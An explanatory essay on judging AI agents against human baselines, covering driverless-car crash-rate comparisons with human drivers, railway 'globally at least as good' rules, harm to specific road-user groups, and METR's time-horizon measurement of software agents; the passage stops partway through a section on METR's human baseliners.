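# Human Baselines as Acceptance Criteria for AI Agents in Open-Ended Situations

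## What it means to accept an AI agent by comparison with a human

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include a driverless taxi and a program that reads a patient's records, books follow-up appointments and drafts discharge instructions. Before such a system goes into use, the company, hospital or ministry in charge has to decide whether it is good enough, often by comparing it with people. If the agent did as well as people in tests, may the organisation release it?

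### Terms, on the road and in a hospital

Unlike a program that answers one question, an agent can go wrong over many steps. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes agents as systems that use tools, keep track of where they are and adapt as they go, so one correct output proves very little. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) gives a detailed hypothetical example of a hospital discharge agent. A coordinating program splits the job among three smaller agents, one for medication, one for insurance and bookings, and one for the patient's instructions.

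A human baseline is a measurement or model of how people perform the task. For the taxi, it might be the number of injury crashes human drivers have per million miles on the same streets. For the discharge agent, it is the hospital's audit of delays and medication errors while staff do the work by hand. Exposure is the amount of activity a failure count covers, measured in miles for the taxi and patient episodes for the discharge agent.

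An acceptance criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before release. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and in *Risk Management Core* (2023) the acceptance criterion determines what counts as "unreasonable". The robotaxi company Waymo uses twelve such criteria and sets targets for them before each round of evaluation (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, 2025). Arora and colleagues want software teams to set targets in advance too. Their hospital discharge agent must cut delays by at least 20% compared with the manual process over 90 patient episodes. The team must write that figure down before it builds anything, because otherwise no result could show that choosing an agent was wrong. A criterion that requires a system to be at least as good as a given human baseline is called a human pass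 bar, and the discharge agent's criterion adds a margin to it.

Certifying a system means stating, based on evidence and with someone accountable, that it is acceptable for a given use. At Waymo, a Safety Board is accountable for each release. In the hospital example, clinicians must approve every upgrade of the underlying model. Certification requires more than reporting a score, because a score can be accurate without anyone being accountable for what happens next.

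The "given use" is limited to an operational domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks to which a system's use is restricted. For each release, Waymo decides whether conditions such as denser fog are in scope, and it caps the fleet's mileage to limit exposure. The discharge agent's domain is defined by the actions it is allowed to take. It may read charts and compare medication lists unsupervised, and it may draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order.

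Much can still happen within those limits. Unbounded situations are conditions of use that nobody can list completely before release. Restricting a car to dry weather in one city rules out snow, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a dry street there. One of Waymo's criteria accounts for this by considering how fast the company is still discovering new scenarios with a high potential for injury. On the hospital ward, insurers' letters and ambiguous case histories create exceptions, and the designers cannot fix the number or order of steps beforehand. Arora and colleagues contrast this with a code review agent that would check proposed changes against explicit style rules. Its steps can largely be listed in advance, which is partly why they conclude that the job does not need an agent. The tasks that justify using an agent therefore tend to be those for which nobody can write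 a complete list of test situations.

### Four forms of human pass bar

"As good as a human" can mean at least four things, and one system can pass on one meaning and fail on another.

The most familiar is a population's failure rate. Count how often people fail over some exposure, count or predict the same for the agent, and require the agent's figure to be lower. In driving the usual name for this is positive risk balance: total harm with the AI system is lower than with the humans it replaces. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) turns it into a separate inequality for each level of injury $x$:

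$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{x,\text{system}} < \lambda_{x,\text{human}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a rate per hour of driving, and any factor $k_s$ above 1 requires the system to do better than people by a margin. For injuries of the second level and above, the human rate in that framework is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or 150 per billion hours. Collisions that other road users cause by misconduct, and that the system cannot prevent, do not count against it. This exclusion is fair only if the human rate also leaves out such collisions. Waymo applies this type of criterion when it compares its predicted collisions per million miles, broken down by severity, with a benchmark derived from human data.

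Alternatively, one can give people the test that the agent took. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, would have a large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the system's result is the percentage of them that it outperforms. Somebody still has to choose a point on that scale, and beating the median person is a very different achievement from beating 99 in 100. (Software agents are also graded by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that they complete at a stated success rate.)

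The human baseline can also be a model instead of real people. A reference driver model is a mathematical model of how a specified kind of human driver would respond to a conflict. Waymo's represents a driver who is unimpaired and already has their eyes on the conflict. Favarò and colleagues describe testing the system and the model in conflicts started by other road users, then judging whether the system did better, worse or the same at avoiding crashes and limiting their severity. Waymo grades the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score, so a good result in one scenario can presumably offset a poor one in the same group. This compares the system with what an attentive person could do, which may be very different from what drivers on the road actually do.

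Finally, the human standard can be described in words. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to frame safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the UN rules on automated driving use nearly the same words. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft of those principles, places this standard above the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. The phrase has no failure rate attached, but the draft translates it into behaviours that an examiner could look for, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules.

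The same section of the Act also requires that road safety in Great Britain be better with the vehicles than without them. A fleet that drove slightly better than today's average motorist could well meet this requirement and still fall short of the standard of a careful and competent driver.

### A precedent from the railways

The idea of accepting a new system because it is no worse than an old one is older than its use for AI. French law has applied it to metros and trams for two decades, under the principle "globally at least as good" (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or in the official wording *au moins équivalent*). According to an earlier guide by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for guided transport and cableways, a decree of May 2003 made the principle compulsory for urban guided transport. STRMTG's current guide, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022),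 states that the overall safety of a new system must at least equal that of the existing system or of comparable ones, allowing for progress in good practice and for experience in operation.

The guide places several restrictions on the "overall" comparison. A gain on individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, cannot be used to offset a shortfall on collective ones, such as derailments. Planners may not count road accidents avoided when people switch from cars to the tram, because that would lower the safety of future systems. The reference system must have run for at least two years with a favourable record and must resemble the new one in function and operating conditions. A reference whose own safety is unsatisfactory cannot be used to justify a new system. If an innovation has no suitable reference, the builder has to use an explicit risk analysis instead. A requirement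 that an AI agent simply cause less total harm than people includes none of these restrictions.

The alternative is an absolute limit on risk, set without reference to any other system. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) quotes the European railway rule of the time. If a technical failure could lead directly to catastrophe, the operator did not have to reduce the risk further once the failure rate was at or below $10^{-9}$ per operating hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) states the rule in ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, as "accept if $E[H] < A_H$ with confidence $1-\alpha$", where $E[H]$ is the expected harm per distance or time, $A_H$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of accepting wrongly.

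A human pass bar tightens when people become safer and loosens when they become less safe, while an absolute limit stays the same. The two can overlap, though, because a regulator could take $A_H$ from human crash data and would then have a human pass bar fixed at the level of one date.

### The comparison as a sum

A human pass bar on total harm is a claim about two sums. Divide the agent's use into types of situation. Let $f_i$ be the share of exposure that falls in type $i$, let $a_i$ be the average harm per unit of exposure when the agent handles it, and let $h_i$ be the same figure for humans. The agent passes if

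$$\sum_i f_i\, a_i \;\le\; \sum_i f_i\, h_i$$

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calculates the risk of an automated car in this way, multiplying the probability of a crash by its consequences and the exposure to the scenario, then summing over all scenarios in the operational domain. Using the same $f_i$ on both sides assumes that the agent meets each type of situation as often as a human would. A car that brakes at odd moments causes conflicts that a human driver would not have had, so the left side should then use the car's own frequencies.

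Here is an example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of harm.

| Type of situation | Share of exposure | Harm, humans | Harm, agent | Added to human total | Added to agent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10 | 4 | 9.8 | 3.92 |
| Rare | 2% | 20 | 100 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Total | 100% | | | 10.2 | 5.92 |

The agent passes with 42% less total harm than a person, although it does five times as much harm in the rare type. It would still pass at fifteen times as much, because its harm there could rise to 314 before its total equalled the person's. If the harms stay as they are in the table, the agent fails once the rare type makes up about 7% of exposure, so moving it to another city could turn a pass into a fail without any change to the software.

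*How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic, which is most troubling when it is clearly worse than for human-driven vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, invent a starker case in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death comes from an automated vehicle rolling through a stop sign. El Filali and Bedar similarly argue that a software agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable however high its average score.

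If nobody had thought of the rare type in the table, both sums would cover only ordinary situations. The comparison would then be 4 against 10, which would make the agent look better than it is. As van Veen puts it, "A man can only identify risks that he can imagine". Crash counts from real roads partly avoid this problem, because they include every recorded crash, whether or not anyone foresaw its type. But they cover only situations that came up during the miles counted.

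### From a passed comparison to a certified agent

When an agent passes a comparison with humans, the result describes how two numbers compare for the particular people and situations tested. To certify the agent, the releasing body has to infer a claim about the agent's use from that result, which takes three steps.

The case for accepting an agent by comparison with humans must connect the people sampled to the intended standard. A hospital may want its discharge agent to match an experienced nurse, but have a baseline drawn from a cross-section of adults. A ministry may want careful and competent driving, but have crash statistics for all drivers, including drunk ones.

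Accepting an agent also means inferring, from how it performed in the situations tested, how it will perform in the situations it meets in use, including those nobody has listed. Burnell and colleagues do not offer their human comparison as a basis for this inference. They write that benchmark results are no substitute for end-to-end tests in the specific context where a system will work.

An argument for accepting an AI agent by comparison with a human must show why doing "no worse" makes the agent "acceptable". Koopman and Widen report two rules on this from the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, issued in 2017. The first says that licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it promises at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving. The second says that technically unavoidable residual risk can be acceptable if the risk balance is positive.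 Koopman and Widen agree that a positive risk balance is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. An industry white paper quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines acceptable risk by what the developer, the law and society will accept. It defines positive risk balance separately and does not make clear how one leads to the other. Only two of Waymo's twelve criteria, the predicted collision rate and the conflict scenarios, directly compare the system with a human benchmark, and Favarò and colleagues hold that no single criterion is sufficient for release.

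## Crash records of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

The case for positive risk balance is that if a driverless fleet would reduce road deaths, waiting for it to become perfect would let more people die. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon's *New York Times* op-ed to this effect in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), on his blog Schneier on Security. The neurosurgeon compared the situation to a medical trial, which doctors stop early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and noted that crashes had killed more than 39,000 Americans the year before. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers.

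Some argue that driverless cars need to be only slightly safer than human drivers to justify their release. Koopman and Widen credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the idea that 10% better than human drivers is enough. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing a slightly better system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

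Schneier also quotes a writer with a forthcoming book on automated driving, who draws the opposite lesson from medicine. The writer argues that somebody would have halted a drug trial that led to so many deaths, and that a drug company cannot excuse deaths by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Several readers replied under the post that trials do make roughly that comparison, because investigators look at whether more people die with the treatment than without it. They are right about trials, but a trial has a control group. Nobody randomly assigns journeys to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers have to build a control group from crash records, and the result depends a good deal on how they do it.

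### Building a crash benchmark

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of the procedure in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They disclose that they all work for Waymo. They used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for 2022, both of which anyone can obtain.

The human baseline includes everyone who drives in the area, even impaired drivers, because the aim was to measure what changes when driverless cars join existing traffic. A baseline of attentive drivers or ride-hailing drivers would measure something different, and public mileage data do not separate those groups.

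A robotaxi company's record shows how often its own vehicles crash over the miles they drive, so the human figure must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes makes human drivers look much safer than they are. Scanlon and colleagues name five earlier publications that made this mistake.

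Next they matched the vehicles, roads and area to those of Waymo's fleet, which consisted of passenger cars on surface streets in a few cities. They therefore excluded trucks, motorcycles and freeways from both the crash counts and the mileage. The table shows how much each choice changes the human crash rate.

| Choice | Human rate before | Human rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count crashed vehicles, not crashes | 1.86 | 3.29 | +78% |
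| Passenger vehicles only | 3.29 | 3.43 | +4% |
| Surface streets only | 3.43 | 4.10 | +19% |
| San Francisco instead of the nation (injury crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones) | 1.76 | 5.82 | 3.3 times |
| Add unreported crashes, first method | 4.10 | 8.94 | 2.2 times |
| Add unreported crashes, second method | 4.10 | 19.8 | 4.8 times |

*Crashed vehicles per million miles, except the first figure, which is crashes per million miles. All rates are national and police-reported unless the row states otherwise.*

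Comparisons also require choosing a severity level. Scanlon and colleagues calculated crash rates for seven levels, from any property damage up to death. Minor crashes are common but people often don't report them, while reports of severe crashes are more complete but few. Scanlon's team advises against using crashes that end with a tow truck, because a robotaxi may need towing for a damaged sensor when a person would have driven home. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found signs of this in federal crash reports. Tow trucks took away only the automated vehicle after 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle after 159, although the automated vehicle had usually been standing still.

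Accounting for unreported crashes is the weakest part of constructing the human baseline. Until June 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required operators of automated vehicles to report practically any contact that caused damage, whereas human drivers report far less. If a share $u$ of crashes goes unreported, the true number is the reported number divided by $1-u$. One estimate of $u$ for damage-only crashes, based largely on a telephone survey and insurance records, is 60%, which means multiplying by 2.5. Another, based on cars fitted with cameras and sensors, is 84%, which means multiplying by 6.25. The last two rows of the table use these two multipliers. A fleet with 12 minor crashes per million miles would be worse than human drivers on the first method and clearly better on the second. The correction is much smaller for injury crashes, of which an estimated 32% go unreported,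 so Scanlon and colleagues prefer the more severe outcomes. Even so, health officials in San Francisco found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries.

Finally, the human crash rate has to reflect driving in the same places and at the same times as the fleet's. A citywide average is not good enough if robotaxis drive mostly downtown, so Waymo now weights the human rate by how much its cars drive in each small part of the city. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and a ride-hailing fleet may well drive a larger share of its miles then than the public does.

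Most of these corrections raise the human rate, which makes Waymo look better by comparison, so an outside check is important given who did the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, later calculated its own human rate for the four cities where Waymo was driving. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that rate as 4.06 per million miles, close to the 4.10 that Scanlon and colleagues found for surface streets nationally.

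### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for just under 9 million. The company compares its crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with a benchmark built in the way just described.

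| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |

*Counts worked back from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count and the human rate as known exactly.*

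A rate ratio of 0.18 means 82% fewer such crashes per mile. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of crashes with any injury falls to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be roughly 74% lower. The figure for serious injuries is the most striking, but it is based on three events, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from 85% to 99%.

Waymo's safety gains vary by crash type. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human crash rate, and in 2 single-vehicle crashes, compared with an expected 72. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but this difference is not statistically significant.

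In many of the remaining front-to-rear crashes, another driver ran into a Waymo car. Jang compared rear-end crashes above a set severity and found that automated vehicles struck another car about 0.12 times as often as they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), whereas human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often. This ratio would make automated cars look safer than they are if their abrupt braking leads other drivers to hit them. Jang checked how often the struck car was stationary and found no sign of this.

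The percentage reduction in injury rate depends on the human benchmark in each city as well as on how Waymo's cars perform. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars had a slightly lower injury rate in Phoenix.

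### A count by outsiders

*Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, used federal crash reports for all highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and did not rely on Waymo's benchmark. The researchers removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that occurred off public roads or under manual control, and those too trivial to count as crashes, which left 736.

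Three reviewers read the operators' written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two had to agree. They did not try to estimate the crashes that people fail to report. They judged a police report unlikely if somebody complained of pain but left the scene, and they counted any crash in which an airbag went off. They judged 22% of the incidents reportable or possibly reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes by Waymo cars with no driver in about 50 million miles.

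For the human side, the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. The rate ratio is then

$$RR = \frac{64 / 50}{900{,}509 / 222{,}000} = \frac{1.28}{4.06} \approx 0.32$$

with distances in millions of miles. That is the 68% reduction the researchers announced. A standard approximation for the 95% interval uses the two counts:

$$\exp\!\left(\ln RR \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{64}+\frac{1}{900{,}509}}\right) \approx 0.25 \text{ to } 0.40$$

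Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64, so if chance were the only source of error, the reduction would be between 60% and 75%.

The count of 64 is subject to errors of judgement as well as chance, because it depends on how readers interpreted accounts that the operators wrote. Jang had a language model apply a similar reasonable-person test to the same federal reports. The model classified 47% of the crashes for which the operator had named a police agency in a separate field as ones that nobody would have reported to the police, almost always because the written account never mentioned the police. Human readers could miss crashes in the same way. But Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human drivers' rate, which means readers would have to have missed 139. Even doubling the 64 would leave Waymo's rate 37% below that of human drivers.

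Teoh and colleagues found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, the city where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses count different things, and there are two likely reasons why the IIHS figure for San Francisco is low. The IIHS analysis compares Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urbanised area, where streets are often quieter than in the dense districts robotaxis serve. California's crash file also seems to lack many damage-only crashes. In Scanlon and colleagues' data, 68% of the San Francisco vehicles in police-reported crashes were in injury crashes, against 29% nationally. In Austin, the IIHS found Waymo 4% worse than people over 555,000 miles. At the four-city human rate, two crashes would be expected over that distance, which is too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people there.

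The researchers have no stake in Waymo and made their own human baseline, but the mileage and the accounts of the crashes came from the company. Waymo was the only operator in the study for which they could calculate a crash rate, because the others do not publish enough mileage data.

### Empty seats and newer cars

Robotaxis differ from ordinary cars in ways unrelated to driving skill. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, a critical Bloomberg article by Zipper (2026), reports that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. The engineer Philip Koopman told Zipper that he would expect a robotaxi to do a third as much harm to its occupants as a taxi for that reason alone. If each carries one passenger half the time, a taxi averages one and a half people, including its driver, and a robotaxi averages half a person.

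Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above the severity threshold injured somebody, against 66% for human drivers. The driverless share rises to 44% when only crashes with someone riding in the automated car are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. This is a share of the gap per crash, and it should not be subtracted from Waymo's reduction per mile. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people in other vehicles and on foot, and that airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the seat. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, which is a good reason to think that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction. The IIHS rate for police-reportable crashes also hardly depends on whether the seats are occupied.

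The other difference is the car itself. Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy". An automated fleet could have 10% fewer deaths than average only because its cars have automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack, while its computer driver is worse than a person would be in the same vehicle. The fleet would have a positive risk balance even though the automation had made it less safe. Insurance claims are evidence against this in Waymo's case. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of claims over 25.3 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, they were still 86% and 90% lower.

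### Deaths, other fleets and the next release

Together, the records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes and injuries per mile than the human drivers around them. But this result is an average for the streets where the cars drove and the software they had at the time, which is usually not what someone deciding whether to release an AI agent wants to know.

The crash records are least conclusive about deaths. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, used these figures to calculate a rate worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles or so. However, he compared every death in a crash that involved a Waymo car with deaths per mile for all vehicles together, the same mismatch as in the example of the two colliding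 cars. The vehicle-level rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco would predict between three and five fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's record is therefore worse than one baseline and better than the other, but either difference could be due to chance. Raifman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, both think the mileage is too small for a clear conclusion. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a fleet would have to drive well over a billion miles to show that it had halved the rate of fatal crashes.

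The record also comes from only one company, Waymo. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe in simulated city traffic. They estimated one crash about every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate they used. No one was offering that system as a public taxi, and simulated crash rates may not match those on real roads. Still, no one has shown that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers. Even Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways and includes no appreciable driving in snow, and remote staff advise the cars when the software is uncertain how to proceed. If the fleet grew faster than the remote staff, the existing record would reflect more support per car than the larger fleet had.

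Waymo pools its driverless miles across all software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a bad one could make a good driver dangerous overnight. Taken literally, his rule would leave most new versions with no usable record. But the worry behind it is sound, and it also affects the intervals above, which are calculated on the assumption that crashes happen independently. Koopman and Widen point out that a fleet shares one computer driver, so a single fault can cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone can withdraw the update.

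Waymo says it uses its acceptance criteria and safety case to decide, before release, whether a system is safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works, not to establish that the system is safe enough. This is a reasonable use of the data, though many of Waymo's supporters draw stronger conclusions from it.

### The argument in the press

Zipper's article appeared in January 2026, in response to the *Times* op-ed and to an editorial in *The Economist* that argued robotaxis were almost certainly saving lives. He concluded that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Henry Liu, who led the Autoware study, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and wanted designed experiments. Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on slow urban streets, while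 people also drive on highways. Waymo replied that its crash and location data are online.

The IIHS study came out six months later, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called it some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform people. Headlines were stronger than the researchers' own statements. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh spoke only of lower crash rates "in the areas they operate", and the president of the IIHS said the result held "on a limited scale". Quartz (2026) reported Waymo's figure of 94% fewer serious crashes through March, along with analysts' reservations about the pre-mapped urban roads.

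The study supersedes Zipper's conclusion about crash frequency, at least for Waymo in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but his headline still holds for deaths. Liu's point about highways is weaker than it seems, because both the IIHS and Waymo exclude freeways from the human data, though faster city roads remain in it. Liu still has no designed experiment and no raw data from the cars.

He also raised the concern that pleasant, cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more by car, an effect that crash rates don't measure. Waymo responds that driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that does not follow from its rates. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, robotaxis could drive over five miles for each human mile they replaced without increasing injury crashes. Trips that replace no driving, such as those people would otherwise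 have made by train, add crashes.

### Who is hurt

Koopman and Widen object that a fall in total deaths can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, possibly one that is already vulnerable. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but where every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the engineer Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, despite the net saving of 900 lives.

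An automated fleet can cause less total harm than human drivers but more harm to one group of road users, just as a lower total can hide a bad result in one type of situation. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended the stricter rule that no category of road user should face more harm than before. If $a_g$ and $h_g$ are the harm to group $g$ with the automated fleet and with human drivers, this rule requires $a_g \le h_g$ for every $g$.

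Waymo's data show no sign of such a transfer for the groups that appear in crash records. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and their rates of injury crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists were 86% and 82% lower than those of human drivers. But Koopman and Widen's list also includes road workers, people with impaired mobility or hearing, and people with darker skin. Waymo's published comparison has no separate figures for these groups, and if it did, most of the counts would be close to zero. Applying the rule to more narrowly defined groups makes it fairer, but it also takes longer to show that a fleet meets it.

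Defenders of early release answer that delay also injures people. If Waymo's rates hold, people driving 100 million miles in its place would have about 310 more injury crashes. Those victims are as real as the child at the school bus, even though nobody can identify them. Somebody who cares only about the number of people hurt should find this decisive. Koopman and Widen do not, partly because they think it matters who bears the risk, and partly because many of the patterns they have in mind could be fixed at reasonable cost. The second reason weakens the argument from delay, because a company that discovers its cars misjudge school buses can keep them away from schools at certain hours while it repairs the fault, and the rest of the fleet can keep saving whatever lives it saves. The argument is strongest against a demand to halt all driverless cars until every group is provably no worse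 off.

It also assumes that the system is already better than people, which is a prediction until the fleet has driven many miles. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety*, conclude that net outcomes are useful for judging performance in the long run but give weak support for a decision to deploy soon. If the prediction is wrong, people on the road during the first years will bear the harm.

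### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys can test whether the public would accept driverless cars that are only slightly safer than the average human driver. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) surveyed an online sample of US drivers. They rated their own ability to drive safely, then stated how safe a self-driving car would have to be for them to feel reasonably safe riding in one, to buy one if all else, including cost, were equal, and to allow such cars on public roads. Most rated themselves safer than the average driver, and on all three questions most wanted the car to be safer than they believed themselves to be.

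Psychologists usually treat the first result as a bias, and some of it surely is. However, a minority of dangerous drivers raises the average crash rate, so most people could be safer than average. Switching to a car that is only slightly safer than average would increase their own risk, even if total crashes fell.

Koopman and Widen cite a more demanding result from 2018, by a different Liu and co-authors, which found that a car four or five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would require one about a hundred times as safe. The human injury rate is between five and six times Waymo's. For serious injuries the ratio is about nineteen, but that estimate is based on three crashes and the true ratio could be as low as seven.

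## Human attempts at the tasks given to software agents

Police files already hold much of the human baseline for robotaxis, because people drive whether or not anyone is studying them. Office work rarely leaves a comparable record, so researchers who want to compare a software agent with people usually have to write tasks, pay people to attempt them, and give the agent the same tasks.

### How a time horizon works

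The best-known measurement of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 are mostly software problems that take one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours.

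Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the time they need becomes the length of each task. An agent then tries every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each agent. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$.

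Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that copies figures from METR's data file, gives these values for three recent models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

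Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon is six times its 80% horizon, so $\beta = \ln 4 / \ln 6 \approx 0.77$. On a task that takes a person two hours, the curve predicts a success probability of $\sigma(0.77 \times \ln(4.9/2)) \approx 0.67$, where 4.9 hours is the 50% horizon. On a five-minute task it predicts 96%, which is still about one failure in 25 attempts.

An agent can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others, even when all of them are close in length to its 50% horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An organisation considering such an agent would therefore need to know which of these groups its own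 work resembles.

An acceptance criterion would also need a much higher success rate than 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is only 21 minutes longer. If the fitted curves held beyond that point, they would cross at a success rate of about 91%, and Opus 4.5 would have the longer horizon at 99%, though both would be under a minute. The curves are not reliable enough to support the 99% figures. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to be growing at a similar rate to the others. That growth rate is useful for forecasting, but a hospital deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how long the 99% horizon is.

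### Whose time it is

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. This is a strong sample by the standards of human baselines, but they are new to every task, which makes them much slower.

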